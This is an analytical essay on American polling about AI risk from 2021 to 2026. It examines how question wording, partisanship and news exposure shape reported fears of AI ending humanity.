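If warnings frighten readers and reassurances calm them, opinion polls should eventually show it. Americans became more concerned about AI around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, when coverage rose tenfold. It is still hard to tell whether concern has followed warnings and reassurances since then. Our World in Data points out that few polls have asked the same question about AI over many years, and most counts of AI news stop in 2024 or earlier.

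### Polls from 2021 to 2026

The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report that 37 percent were more concerned in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The overall share has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, but between 2023 and June 2026 the share rose from 42 to 55 percent among people under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 percent among people aged 50 to 64.

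The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

Neither question mentions catastrophe, so someone afraid of extinction and someone afraid of losing a job can give the same answer. Worry about jobs may well explain much of the recent turn against AI. McClain and Park found that 71 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 percent in 2024.

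YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI could "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The figures below come from YouGov's April 2023 report, YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). The marketing site MarketingProfs reported the result for late 2024.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
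| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points. The margin on the difference between two such polls is √(4² + 4²), or nearly 6 points. The fall to 36 percent and the later rise to 45 are too big to be sampling error, but the change from June 2025 to spring 2026 could easily be.

Just as many Americans feared extinction from AI in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, with a dip in between. Reassuring coverage may have caused the dip, but people may also have relaxed because they had got used to chatbots or were hearing fewer warnings. There is no count of warnings and reassurances for those years that could separate these explanations.

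The questions around this one also changed. In April 2023, it was the last of three. In the published list for spring 2026, it comes after 29 others, and the one just before it asks whether people would trust generals or AI systems with decisions about deadly force. Answering that question first could make respondents more pessimistic.

### Five wordings, five answers

The reported share of Americans who fear AI will destroy humanity depends heavily on what the pollster asked. The table compares five recent polls. SmarterArticles reported the Yahoo News and Politico polls. The others are from YouGov, from Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), and from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

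| Poll | Date | What the pollster asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News | October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| YouGov | March–April 2026 | How concerned are you that it will end the human race? | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument (voters only) | May–June 2026 | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
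| Public First for Politico | September 13–15, 2026 | How big is the risk that AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30, 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The Yahoo News and Argument polls both asked about likelihood, yet one figure is nearly twice the other. Fear is unlikely to have halved in the eight months between them, since YouGov's series was level or rising. The polls sampled different groups and used different wording. "Destroy humanity" can mean the ruin of civilization, whereas "extinct" means that nobody survives. The figure at the other end of the range measures concern, and a person can be somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very improbable.

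Some answers are logically inconsistent. When YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI ending the human race, only 41 percent were concerned. AI is a technology, so the figure should be at least as high as the one for AI alone, which was 45 percent in spring 2026. The gap is within the margin of error, but it is still a reason to be wary of treating any of these numbers as a measure of settled belief.

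### Before and after September 2026

SmarterArticles wrote of the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that "the belief rose on cue", citing the rise from 53 percent in a Yahoo News poll to 63 percent in Politico's. But the Yahoo News figure counted people who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while Politico's counted people who saw "at least a moderate risk" of it, which is a much weaker claim. Of Politico's 63 percent, 26 points came from people who chose "moderate", the mildest answer that counted. The Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was accurate, but only 37 percent saw the risk as significant or thought the outcome almost certain.

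The best comparison comes from a question that the Quinnipiac University Poll asked in both March and September. In September, 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed from March. Opinion had already worsened by March, when Quinnipiac reported that a growing number of people expected more harm than good. If the heavily publicized warnings about AI changed how Americans felt about it, the change didn't appear in the answers to this question.

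A question about daily life is a poor way to detect fear of extinction, so that fear might show up elsewhere. Someone who became convinced in September that AI could kill everyone by 2036 might still expect it to be useful at work until then. YouGov's polls do suggest that concern has risen. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll taken on September 18–21, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar trend in Britain.

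In the United States, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not conservatives. Between 2023 and September 2026, the share who were concerned went from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If three in ten adults are liberals, this increase alone would add almost 6 points to the national total. But a comparison with 2023 can't show how much of the change happened in September.

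One possible reason conservatives' concern didn't change is that a politician they trust reassured them. President Trump said on September 11 that he had no concerns about extinction, and he soon called the fears a hoax. A week later, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. The parties had been much closer on a milder question earlier in the summer. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to affect the country badly.

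This resembles the split between Sean Hannity's and Tucker Carlson's viewers in 2020, but the evidence is far weaker. The two questions differed, and liberals could have grown more worried for reasons other than what Trump said about extinction, such as his opposition to regulating AI companies. Republicans had also heard a warning from one of their own senators, Ted Cruz.

Even a perfect pair of polls, with the same question on September 7 and September 21, couldn't show what reassurance did. Within those two weeks Coxon resigned, the heads of the leading AI companies backed a slower pace of development, Trump dismissed the danger, and the midterm campaign went on, with data centers as an issue. OpenAI also announced its solution to a famous mathematical problem that month. Suppose concern had risen by 10 points. Any of these combinations would produce that result:

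| Effect of warnings | Effect of reassurances | Effect of everything else | Change in the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| +20 | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| +3 | −3 | +10 | +10 |

Reassurance has no effect in the first row, cancels half the effect of the warnings in the second, and cancels all of it in the third, where the whole rise comes from other news. A poll that shows no change is equally ambiguous. Quinnipiac's steady figure could mean that the warnings had no effect or that reassurance cancelled their effect completely.

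### People who follow the news

Researchers can better estimate the effect of news by comparing people who follow it with people who don't. In autumn 2020, a survey firm again surveyed 1,205 of the 1,936 people who had taken part in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment that March. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) used both rounds to test whether following technology news in March predicted a change in support for AI.

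Public opinion did follow the coverage, toward more support for AI. People who followed technology news nearly every day moved about 0.3 points further in AI's favor, on a scale from 0 to 4, than people who followed it less than a few times a month. That estimate accounts for their support in March, their politics, their education and several other differences. Brewer and colleagues attribute this to people drifting toward whichever frame they see more often. Over those months, 55 percent of coverage presented AI as a source of social progress and 33 percent as a Pandora's box.

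When interviewers asked participants what first came to mind about AI, 13 percent mentioned something dangerous and 9 percent mentioned progress, although progress was the more common theme in the news. Only 56 of the 1,936 participants mentioned AI taking over or ending the world. The link between news and support was absent among people who seldom watched science fiction and seldom talked about technology, and it grew stronger the more people did either.

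A survey of 1,206 American adults is consistent with this. In *How the Public Makes Sense of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Lee and colleagues found that people who got more information about AI from the media supported AI more strongly, especially if they felt angrier or less hopeful about it. Information from other people had no clear link with support.

Neither study provides much evidence about reassurance, because both measured support for AI rather than fear of it. Also, someone who reads twice as many articles about AI sees roughly twice as many warnings and reassurances, so comparing people by how much they read can't separate the effects of the two. The hopeful coverage that Brewer and colleagues counted was mostly about benefits, such as AI helping doctors fight the coronavirus.

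Enthusiasm for AI may also lead people to follow news about it. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 91 percent of heavy AI users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 53 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. The heavy users were also less likely to expect AI to affect the country badly (29 percent, compared with 54 percent of the non-users). People who like AI use it, read about it and support it, which would produce a correlation between news and support even if no article had changed anyone's mind. Brewer and colleagues' repeated interviews reduce this problem by comparing changes in support, but they don't remove it, because someone who is becoming keener on technology may start following the news before their opinion of AI improves.

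### Reasons for not worrying

People who reject the warnings often give the same reasons as the experts reporters quote. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether they agreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) that lowering the odds of AI wiping out humanity should be a priority worldwide, along with tackling dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Thirty-one percent disagreed. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations into themes, and one answer could contain several.

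| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Closest reassuring claim in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Priority |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Probability |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | Time |
| People will control it | 8.8% | Control |
| AI will bring benefits | 8.8% | None |
| AI isn't capable of it | 5.0% | Capability |

One participant wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and concluded that the danger wasn't close. Peter Lund made the same argument in his remark about train tickets. Another participant remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. A few dismissed the fear as science fiction, as Yann LeCun did three years later.

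The resemblance doesn't mean that people got these ideas from the news. Anyone who uses Siri can discover that it makes mistakes. A professor, a reporter and a reader may all raise the same objection because it's obvious. If so, a reassuring quote may often confirm what a reader already thinks, and so change fewer minds than its popularity suggests.

The list doesn't include the claim that warnings are marketing. That claim may have spread since 2023, but it hasn't convinced everyone. About half of the people in Politico's September poll thought the AI leaders who issued the warnings believed them. That share is high given that 74 percent of people in a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

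"Other problems matter more" probably came first because the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many people objected to that comparison. The table covers only people who disagreed with the statement, so the 36 percent who gave this reason are about 11 percent of everyone surveyed.

Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people saw no need to worry now because AI couldn't yet cause extinction. These people may have been assuming that AI won't gain that ability soon, or that there will be time to respond if it does. Lund's remark doesn't address these assumptions either.

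### Feared but not ranked

In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Jain reports that 25 percent of all voters expected extinction but didn't rank AI that high, which leaves about 2 percent who did both. So roughly 7 percent of the voters who expected extinction made AI a top issue, compared with 5 or 6 percent of other voters. The figures are rounded, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to how voters ranked AI.

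SmarterArticles offers other evidence for this gap, some of it weak. In March 2026, Gallup asked people how much they worried about 16 topics. Health care came first, with 61 percent worried a great deal. AI's absence from the results doesn't show a lack of concern, because Gallup didn't ask about it. A London march in February, which the organizers called the largest ever held about AI safety, drew only around 300 people, though it took place before the alarm of the autumn.

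Part of the gap arises because people can tell a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity without having to act on that answer. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 45 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 28 percent expected it to have a negative effect on their own lives. At least 17 percent were therefore concerned about the end of humanity without expecting to be worse off themselves. These answers can be consistent, since people can worry about something improbable or something that will happen after their death, but they suggest that many people were thinking of a remote possibility.

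Other priorities explain a good deal more. People who can name only two issues have to leave out others they care about, and a medical bill is more urgent than AI risk. Many people also see other threats as likely causes of extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three of the most likely causes, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Presumably few of those who chose nuclear war name it as a top issue at elections, so the gap may reflect how people think about catastrophes in general.

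The ranking also changes when people don't have to choose among issues. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that, in October 2026, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers. People can call every issue very important, so this result doesn't contradict The Argument's, but it is evidence that the public isn't indifferent.

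Low efficacy, the feeling that nothing one does will help, is harder to assess because these polls didn't measure it. Americans do favor particular responses. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that the public wants AI slowed but not stopped. But this support doesn't show whether people expect such measures to be adopted. Ortutay and Sanders reported that few people thought either party was better at handling AI, and a voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has little reason to base a vote on the issue.

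Reassurance can explain only some of this. Evidently, the voters who say extinction is likely have not accepted that it is improbable or that companies have AI under control. They may have accepted that it is far away or that other problems are more urgent, and so given it lower priority. But people can believe those things without having read a reassuring article, and no poll has asked these voters what they have read.

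Jain's own explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their lives, and then opinion can change fast. Data centers are a good example, because a proposed one has a specific location and its neighbors can object at a council meeting. Between early spring and early summer 2026, opposition to building one nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent in the Annenberg survey, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people both times, so a change in who answered can't explain the rise.
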